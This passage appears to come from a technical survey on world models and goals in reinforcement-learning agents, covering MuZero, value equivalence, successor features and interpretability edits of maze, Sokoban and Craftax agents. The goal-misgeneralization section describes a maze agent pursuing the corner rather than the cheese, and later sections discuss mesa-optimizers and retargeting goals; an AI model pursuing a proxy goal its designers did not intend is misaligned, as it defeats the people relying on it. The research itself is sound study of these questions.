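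MuZero, planning with its learned model instead of the true rules, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. In Go, it also performed about as well as a search that used the true rules when both had ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the benefit of searching more levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model is less accurate for these games.

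### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. A model consists of the expected reward $r(s,a)$ for each action and the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to every state. Looking one step ahead gives

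$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

A second model, with its own rewards and probabilities, gives its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. The two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

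A model can be wrong about anything that leaves these averages unchanged.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) simplify the condition by requiring only that the model's value function match the true one, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$, for every policy in the set. This works because look-ahead, repeated often enough, converges on the policy's true value function whatever its starting values. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far a model is from meeting this condition, so a model with a low loss is close to value equivalence.

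### Two squares that can become one

A small game shows what a value-equivalent model can leave out. A player moves a counter from a start square to a red square or a green square. From either one, the player can exit and earn one point, or stop and earn nothing.

If a policy treats the two colours alike and takes the exit with probability $q$, then with $\gamma = 1$ the red square, the green square and the start all have the value $q$. A smaller model can replace red and green with a single state M, reached by either first move, with the same exit and the same point. M and the start then both have the value $q$, so the smaller model is value equivalent for all these policies, including the best one, which always takes the exit. MuZero must also predict the right move, but that move is the same on both squares, so nothing in its loss would require the model to distinguish the two squares.

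Whether the red and green squares can be merged depends on which policies are considered. If a policy takes the exit from red but stops on green, the two squares have different values, and M can't represent both.

It also depends on the goal. Suppose the player now earns a point only for stopping on red. In the real game, moving to red is worth 1 and moving to green is worth 0. The smaller model doesn't distinguish the two squares. Both moves lead to M, so they have the same value whatever reward M receives.

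Grimm and colleagues prove a general version. If part of a state doesn't affect the values, such as the background of an image, a model can let that part change in any way and still have correct values. They also prove that a policy that is best in a model with correct values for every policy is best in the real environment. This guarantee does not carry over to a different reward, because the values assume a particular one.

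### Unfamiliar actions and long sequences

In practice, the models MuZero learns are less accurate than the theory requires. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. The experiments compared the total reward the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but the errors then grew steadily, even when the actions were ones the agent itself would choose and the sequence was no longer than those the model was trained to predict.

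The researchers also tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four actions in the other tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later.

He and colleagues then made the search depend more on the model by giving every action the same initial probability and replacing the value network with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. They conclude that MuZero's policy both saves time and keeps the search among action sequences that the model predicts well.

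This is a problem for reusing MuZero's model with a new goal, because the new goal will often require actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least reliable for those actions. However, He and colleagues did not change the goal in their experiments, and their tasks did not include a board game.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. In both board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. Boards also blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point, a move that no training game contains.

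In one Gomoku search, Black completed five in a row and the search continued until White also had five, but the value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of the game, even though such states tend to decode into blurred boards. These states therefore preserve the result better than the board, as one would expect when the model is trained to predict the result and training holds the result fixed after the game ends.

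Search makes up for some of the errors. In Go, individual value estimates became less accurate with each step, but their average over 15 or 30 successive steps was much more accurate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. More search kept improving play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse beyond a few thousand simulations.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the MuZero network and added its errors to the loss, which pushed the hidden states to contain the board. The readable boards therefore don't show that an ordinary MuZero network keeps track of the board. But the results show that keeping the board need not hurt play. The version with a decoder was rated 1,089 in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku, against 1,000 for versions without one. The gain may be due to chance, since Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131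 across different decoder settings with no clear pattern.

### Predicting the observation as well

Another way to improve the model is to make its hidden states consistent. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a program called EfficientZero adds the error

$$\left(z_{t+1} - M(z_t, a_t)\right)^2$$

to MuZero's loss. $M(z_t, a_t)$ is the hidden state that the model predicts after an action, and $z_{t+1}$ is the encoding of what the agent really observes next. This gives the model more to learn from, but it doesn't force the model to keep any particular fact. In the game with coloured squares, an encoder that gives red and green the same hidden state makes this error zero.

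Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains a model with one output to reconstruct what the agent sees and a separate output to predict the reward. A model that merged the red and green squares would reconstruct the image incorrectly, so training preserves their colour even while the colour has no effect on the reward.

Among agents that learn their own world model, Dreamer comes close to Shannon's division between rules and scoring. To change its goal, a programmer could keep the dynamics and train a new reward output on examples of stopping on red. The policy and value function would also need retraining. He and colleagues note that Dreamer computes its policy only from experience that its model generates, so this retraining could happen without acting in the real environment.

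The separation is limited because the model learns from places that the old policy visited, so it may know little about the places that matter for the new goal. He and colleagues also point out that predicting everything visible uses up capacity on details irrelevant to the task, which Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero partly to avoid. Still, He and colleagues suspect that the richer training signal from predicting everything visible may help a model generalise when data is scarce.

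### Does training to win remove other facts?

A perfect player does not need facts that never affect the result. People disagree about whether real training removes such facts from a network.

An agent trained only to win may not learn a model of the game if it can win without one. In a version of Othello where the first player can win immediately by pressing a button, the best agent presses the button and needs to know nothing about discs. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they give perfect results without containing any chess concepts. Even a network that starts with a good world model may not use it. If someone trains the lower layers to predict legal moves, freezes them, and trains new layers on top to win, the new layers may still ignore the board model below when simpler rules of thumb win just as often.

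Critics reply that this reasoning describes where training would end if it ran forever. Many settings of the weights produce the same perfect play, some with a full model of the board and some without, and the reward doesn't favour one over another. The network's starting point and the changes training makes most easily determine which of these settings it reaches. Developers also stop training long before a large network reaches its best possible performance.

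In practice, the answer probably depends on the network's size and training history. A large network that begins with broad knowledge has room to keep it. A small network trained to imitate the large one at a single task may never learn facts that the task doesn't require, so it would lack them if someone later gave it a goal that refers to them.

Some of the evidence usually cited on this question is weak. A program that plays from an endgame database still needs a move generator to find the positions it can reach, so it still contains the rules, but in a different part of the program. The Othello model trained on expert games seems to have a worse model of the board than the one trained on random games, but neither was trained to win. AlphaZero's last layers still show which pieces are on the board, but this doesn't settle the question either, because almost any piece can affect the result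 of a chess game.

A better test would add irrelevant information to the input, such as a colour for each square that changes at random between games. Researchers could then train a network to win and measure how easily a probe can read the colours from its later layers at several stages during training.

### Why more goals require more facts

In the coloured-squares game, a model that has to serve both goals can't merge red and green. Grimm and colleagues' theory of value equivalence generalises this idea. Each goal has its own value functions, so a model that must plan correctly for more goals has to give correct averages for more functions. Adding goals can therefore shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it.

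When the rewards are known, the set of acceptable models shrinks as the model must be value equivalent for more policies and functions. In an environment with ten states and two actions, a table of all transition probabilities contains 180 numbers that can vary freely. Suppose the model must be value equivalent for five independent functions and two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. At most 100 degrees of freedom then remain. With ten independent functions, none remain, and only the true model is acceptable.

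### The general-agents theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent can see the current state and has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other.

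The agent receives a goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is called its depth. A goal may also let the agent choose between sequences. The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of success, for every goal of depth up to $n$, is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

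An experimenter can work out a transition probability from such an agent by having it choose between two goals. Suppose an action in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with an unknown probability. The agent has to go to $s$, take the action, return to $s$, and repeat this for $n$ attempts. It can aim for either at most $r$ or more than $r$ of the attempts to lead to $s'$. Richens and colleagues make the two goals incompatible, so the agent's actions reveal which one it has chosen. The experimenter then raises $r$ until the choice changes.

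If the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the chances are:

| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than $r$ |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than $r$ |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most $r$ |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most $r$ |

A perfect agent chooses differently at $r = 2$ and $r = 3$, which happens only if the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. The experimenter therefore learns the approximate probability without seeing any attempts. More attempts narrow the range, while a less competent agent makes it less precise. With $\delta = 0.4$, for example, the agent may choose either option at $r = 2$, because 38.3% is more than 60% of 61.7%.

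Repeating the procedure for every action and pair of states gives an estimate $\hat P$ of all the transition probabilities. The error is at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 101 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions and still know very little about rare events. When an outcome is certain, as in most rules of movement, the limit is zero.

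The result depends on longer goals. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that only pursue goals due at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They made the agents more competent by training them on longer records of random actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

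### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what information the policy contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses that information. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions without containing a separate world model. To recover the world model, the experimenter has to compare the agent's choices under many goals, each in a separate run. A probe of a network's activity during any single run might therefore not find the complete model.

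So an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have knowledge of the world, but it might not keep that knowledge in a separate module or separate features. The theorem assumes a broad kind of separation by function, in the sense used for the devaluation tests on rats, and derives from it that the agent has knowledge of the world.

The theorem doesn't apply to most game-playing agents. AlphaZero doesn't take a goal as input. KataGo takes a komi and some rules as input, but nearly all its goals are versions of holding more territory. Chess also violates one of the theorem's assumptions about the environment, because pawns can't move backwards, so once a pawn has advanced, play can't return to earlier positions.

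Adapting to a change in the rules is harder than adapting to a new goal. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result about agents that adapt to changed environments. They conclude that these agents need strictly more knowledge than agents that adapt only to new goals, because they must also know which parts of the environment cause which others.

### Successor features

Instead of hoping that training separates knowledge from goals, a designer can build the separation into the value function. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

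$$r = \phi \cdot w$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happens at a step, such as how much food and water an animal gets, and the weights $w$ describe how much each is worth. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

where $\psi^\pi$, the successor features, are the expected totals of each feature from then on, with later amounts discounted. When the animal stops being hungry and becomes thirsty, only $w$ changes.

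Suppose an animal can go left to a field with three units of food and two of water. If it goes right, it reaches a fork, where it can choose an orchard with two units of food and one of water or a lake with five units of water and no food. An animal that wants food would choose the orchard at the fork, and one that wants water would choose the lake. Without discounting, the successor features are:

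| Policy and first action | Food | Water | Value if only food counts | Value if only water counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food policy, left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Food policy, right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Water policy, left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Water policy, right | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that has learned only the food policy correctly goes left for food. If it becomes thirsty, it can recalculate the values immediately, but it goes left again and gets two units of water instead of five. Its successor features for going right are based on the agent choosing the orchard, so the old goal still affects its predictions about the world.

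Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. For a new goal, the agent calculates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. With both policies above, a thirsty agent goes right. It also goes right if a unit of food is worth 1 and a unit of water is worth 2, a goal it never trained for, because the highest value for going right is 10 and the highest for going left is 7. Barreto and colleagues prove that this method performs at least as well as every stored policy if the values are exact. If each value is off by at most $\epsilon$, the method can fall short of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

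*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to new rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features, and shows that the rewards from earlier tasks can serve as features. But if the features don't record the colour of a square, changing their weights cannot make the agent prefer red.

Leela's setting for the value of a draw is a simple case of the same method. The features are a win, a draw and a loss, their expected totals are the three probabilities from the value head, and the weights are 1, $d$ and −1. KataGo's ownership output could work similarly, with one feature for each point on the board. Reversing all the weights would reward a player for having little territory, but the ownership predictions would still be based on how both sides played under the old goal. Storing more policies for one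 side therefore wouldn't fully solve the problem.

### Goals that change in parts

Changing goals may also lead a network to develop separate parts without a designer specifying them. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published simulations of networks evolving through random changes and selection. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarises the result. When the goal stayed constant, the networks usually evolved without clear modules, and even a modular network soon gained connections that improved its performance but made it less modular. When the goal kept switching between different combinations of the same sub-goals, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. After each switch, the connections between modules quickly changed, while the modules stayed in place.

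For example, a network might first learn to detect whether a pattern appears on both sides of an image, and later whether it appears on either side. Both tasks require recognising the pattern on each side, and only the rule for combining the two answers changes. If each side has its own module, the network can keep both modules and relearn only the combination, which is close to keeping knowledge separate from a goal. Reusing the modules would help much less with a goal that depended on something neither of them detects.

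The networks in these simulations have to change again after every switch, like a Hex network retrained for misère Hex, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same when a user changes the komi. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer biological match to KataGo, in which the same genes have to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions. Modules can arise in this case too, because they let a new pattern develop without disturbing the old ones.

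Varying the target doesn't always make a network more modular. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets and did not become more modular under any settings tried. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time, but modularity still did not increase when only half the genes affected success. A constant goal can also produce modules if connections are penalized. The effect of varied goals on a game network may therefore depend on what the goals share and on how training changes the weights. A test could train some copies of KataGo with fixed komi and others with varied komi, then compare how far each copy separates its predictions of territory from its evaluation of who is winning.

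## Finding and changing goals in small trained agents

A network that plays only one game may have learned the game's win condition, or it may have learned something that always accompanied winning in training. In a small artificial world, an experimenter can test which it learned by moving whatever earns the reward. Such worlds are also convenient for trying to change a goal directly, by editing the network's activity or weights.

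### A maze agent trained with cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It kept its skill at solving mazes but used it to pursue an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of test to Evan Hubinger in 2019.

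Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained with a region of 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million weights and takes a small picture of the maze as input. They tested it on 5,239 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge at some junction, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Networks trained with a region of 1×1 or 2×2 squares never went for cheese outside the 5×5 corner, so a little variety in training seems to have been enough to make the agent pursue the cheese itself.

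Three distances between the cheese, the junction and the corner predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese close to the junction. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as path length, although the evidence for this is weaker. An agent that planned the quickest route to the cheese would consider only path length. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

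### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the position of the cheese, with a little other information.

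The researchers then set a single one of the 32,768 activation values, in channel 55, to +5.5 and left the picture of the maze as it was. The mouse often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of the maze, chose a target square, and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to that square, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the right step at each point. Averaged over all open squares in 13×13 mazes, $P$ was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

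These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. If each of ten steps had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. The agent could also arrive after a wrong turn, which the measure doesn't count.

The edits worked less well the farther the target square was from the route to the upper right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

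They also tried to steer the agent by changing the network's activity. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at the start, and took the difference in activity as a "cheese" direction. Subtracting this direction during play made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test on 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. They found a second direction by comparing activity on a maze with and without an open path to the upper right corner. Adding this direction drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

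### A changed goal, plan or perception

The mouse changes course in these experiments, but that doesn't show that its goal has changed. Editing an agent's goal changes which outcomes it pursues. Editing its plan changes its route to the same outcome, and editing its perception changes the facts it acts on, such as where the cheese is.

Further tests can show whether an edit changed the agent's goal, its plan or its perception. Suppose the edited agent sets off along a new route and the experimenter blocks that route. The agent should look for another way to the new destination if its goal has changed, or to the old one if only its plan has changed. An edit that works through perception should have the same effect as changing the real maze.

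By this last test, the cheese direction mostly affects perception. Subtracting it often made the agent behave as if the researchers had removed the cheese from the picture. This is guaranteed at the starting square, where subtracting the difference from the activity with cheese gives exactly the activity without cheese. But it also happened in the rest of the maze, with exceptions in a few mazes. A direction from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a direction that represented how much the cheese is worth should work wherever the cheese is.

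The rats in the devaluation experiments could still find their pellets but refused to eat them. The edited mouse acts as if the cheese were not there. An agent that located the cheese and avoided it would be much better evidence of a changed goal.

The edit to channel 55 is harder to classify. It seems to put imaginary cheese in the maze and leave the agent's goal unchanged. This can substitute for a new goal if someone only wants to send the agent to a particular square, but not if the new goal is something other than reaching a square, such as avoiding cheese or visiting the corner before eating it.

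The direction for the corner is ambiguous too. Mini and colleagues suggest that adding it raises the priority the network gives to going there. But the two mazes they compared differ by a stretch of open path, so adding the direction may instead make the network respond as if that path were there.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing recurrent network, which carries its internal activity from one move to the next. Unlike AlphaZero or MuZero, the network has no separate search program. It applies its three layers three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

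Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no push would follow. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often early in a level. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse.

These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets over successive passes through the network. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route. It formed routes even on boards with no player to push the boxes.

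Each prediction has its own direction $w_k$ in the network's activity, so the researchers could try to change the plan by adding the direction to the activity $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the appropriate direction where the long route began. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

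| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random directions | Box goes the long way | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked, perhaps because a strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, but their success varied widely. The trained directions did better in every layer.

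These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, which was still to put every box on a target. They may also have affected its perception. Walls are correctly labeled "never" because the agent can't step onto them, so adding the "never" direction to an open square may make it look blocked. Without the "never" edits, success fell much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent blocked a corridor it needed later and failed them all. When Bush and colleagues edited its plan at the corridor's entrance, it solved levels it otherwise failed. Giving the network a few extra passes before the first move had a similar effect, because it then had time to extend a route back from the far end.

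Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, much further than researchers have traced look-ahead in Leela. In the table, the best case counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked. For boxes, the alternatives were the other three directions, excluding pushes that would obviously leave the box stuck.

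| What the edit was meant to change | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the closest to a goal of the variables in this table, and editing it worked least often. But its probe was the least accurate, so the probe may not have found the direction the network uses.

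When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually formed and followed a better one. This is strong evidence that the agent's goal had not changed, because an agent with a new goal would have kept pursuing it.

### How the Sokoban network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning mechanism from the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, 59 of which directly mark future paths. For example, a channel for pushing right is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

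Suppose a box is on the second square of an empty row and a target is on the sixth. The agent has to push the box right from squares two, three, four and five. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first marks square two, because of the box, and square five, because of the target. Other weights then extend the path forward to square three and backward to square four, which completes it. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network tries straight paths first.

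If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it as far as a square where another direction is possible. When Taufeeque and colleagues made this activity positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. Two paths from the same square suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous move. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Direct edits to the path channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the agent, which is better than the best-case results with probes. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output succeeded in 99.7% of cases. This was the highest success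 rate in these experiments, but we learn the least about goals from it because the edit only overwrites the network's answer.

Knowledge and evaluation overlap in this mechanism. The weights that extend a path encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model. The activity along the path represents where the box will go, but it also acts as a value because the agent chooses the path with stronger activity. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head estimates the remaining reward by counting the active squares.

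In training, each step lowered the score by 0.1 points, so shorter paths were better. The network usually chooses a shorter path because it connects a box to a target sooner. The preference isn't stored as a number, and the activity along a path does not reflect its length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. Changing this preference would require changing how paths grow.

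Some changes to the path-building weights affect the network's skill but not its goal. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15×15 squares, because activity faded along long paths. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25×25.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The earlier Sokoban study found no sign, with low confidence, that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best, but the newer work shows paths competing. The goal of filling targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths at target squares, rather than given to the planner as a separate piece of information that someone could replace. Changing the goal would require making those paths start somewhere else, which none of the edits above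 did.

### New goals in an open-ended game

Sokoban gives an agent only one goal, so in *Searching for Goals* Bush next tried Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to complete a series of increasingly difficult achievements. If it chose a current goal and then planned how to reach it, changing that goal might redirect its whole plan.

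Bush trained probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes that read only the agent's input, because the surroundings and the inventory often make the next useful task obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals. This doesn't rule out that the network represents goals, since the probes could have learned to recognise situations instead. A better test would use situations that look the same to the agent but call for different goals.

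Editing the weights worked better. Bush trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for it to match the retrained agent on the new task. Copying other weights made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

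Few weights changed partly because the penalty encouraged training to concentrate its changes, so their small number does not by itself show that the network keeps its goals in a small, replaceable part. The weights were also specific to particular goals, and Bush found no common set that could direct the agent towards any chosen goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do as steps towards its original achievements.

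Bush thinks the agent has reflexes for particular goals, such as collecting coal when it sees some, and that the copied weights strengthen some of these reflexes. The reflexes are partly retargetable in this sense. Bush found no long-range reasoning that one could direct toward a new goal.

An earlier search for an agent's objective relied on a similar idea. The researcher expected that if an agent already understood its world, training it on a second reward would mainly change its objective, so the change in its weights would show where the objective was. Reversing that change should then have reversed the agent's new inclination, but it did not. One problem is that further training also changes the policy and what the network knows about the world. Another is that reversing a change that strengthens a behaviour need not produce the opposite behaviour. For example, subtracting Mini and colleagues'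 corner direction did not repel the mouse.

In another project, a researcher trained a small agent to pick up coloured keys and kept switching the reward between blue and purple. At first, the agent couldn't learn either task within one training period. Later, it could switch colours within a period of the same length and usually finish with over 90% of the maximum reward. The agent had therefore kept something useful for both tasks, as in Kashtan and Alon's simulations of networks with changing goals. The researcher hoped to find the part of the agent that specified the colour and edit it so that the agent would collect a colour it had never been trained to collect. At that stage, the researcher had shown only that the agent could switch between the two trained colours with more training.

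### Pursuing the new goal from new starting points

If an edit has given an agent a new goal, the agent should pursue it competently from starting points and around obstacles that the experimenter did not plan for. It should also not need a new edit at each step.

The Sokoban edits can't pass this test because they change routes on particular squares, not the goal. Moving a box to another part of the level would require different edits. The network itself does better on it, since it can plan for its usual goal on unfamiliar boards and change its route when a wall appears.

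The edit to the maze agent was partly successful. It worked in many mazes and for many target squares, and the network found its own way around the walls. But the mouse always started in the lower left corner, and the success rate fell for targets far from its usual route. Some of that weakness comes from the original agent, which often ignores real cheese too. A fair test would therefore start the mouse on random squares and compare how often it reaches imaginary cheese with how often it reaches real cheese in the same place.

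The agents with copied weights performed well over 1,000 episodes, so their new behaviour did not depend on one chosen situation. However, the copied weights came from 50 million steps of practice at the new task. The result shows that a small change to the weights can store what an agent learned from that practice, but not that the agent could have used its old knowledge for the new goal without practising.

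## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart in principle

When the edited maze agent walks to an empty square, we can describe it as believing there is cheese there or as wanting to reach the square. Some researchers argue that an agent's choices can never settle which description is right, because a change in its values can cancel out a change in its beliefs. Different pairs of beliefs and values then give the same choices, whereas in the two small game trees different rules gave the same values.

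### Trading beliefs for values

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, derives the exchange for an agent that doesn't know which of several worlds it is in and can't affect which one it is. The agent gives world $w$ the probability $P(w)$. Action $a$ leads to the outcome $r(a,w)$ in that world, and the utility $U$ measures how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

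$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

Now double the weight of some of the worlds. Let $f(w)$ be 2 in those worlds and 1 in the others, and let $Z=\sum_w P(w)f(w)$, so that dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The new beliefs and utilities are

$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)\,f(w)}{Z}, \qquad U'(o,w) = \frac{U(o)}{f(w)}$$

When the agent multiplies them, $f$ cancels:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(r(a,w),w) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

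Every action's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as before.

Suppose a chess player faces an unknown opponent who is careless or careful, with a probability of 0.5 each. Doubling the weight of the careless opponent gives 2/3 and 1/3. The player can set a trap or make a solid move:

| | Trap | Solid move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning against a careless opponent | 90% | 70% |
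| Chance of winning against a careful opponent | 20% | 50% |
| Expected utility with beliefs 1/2 and 1/2, every win worth 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| With beliefs 2/3 and 1/3, every win worth 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| With beliefs 2/3 and 1/3, a win against a careless opponent worth 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Changing only the beliefs makes the player choose the trap. Also halving the utilities in the first world restores the original ranking, and both expected utilities become 2/3 of their original values.

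The new utility has to depend on the world as well as the outcome, although Taylor's notation shows only the outcome. The same win is worth 1 against one opponent and 1/2 against the other. The exchange fails if we require a win to have the same utility against both opponents.

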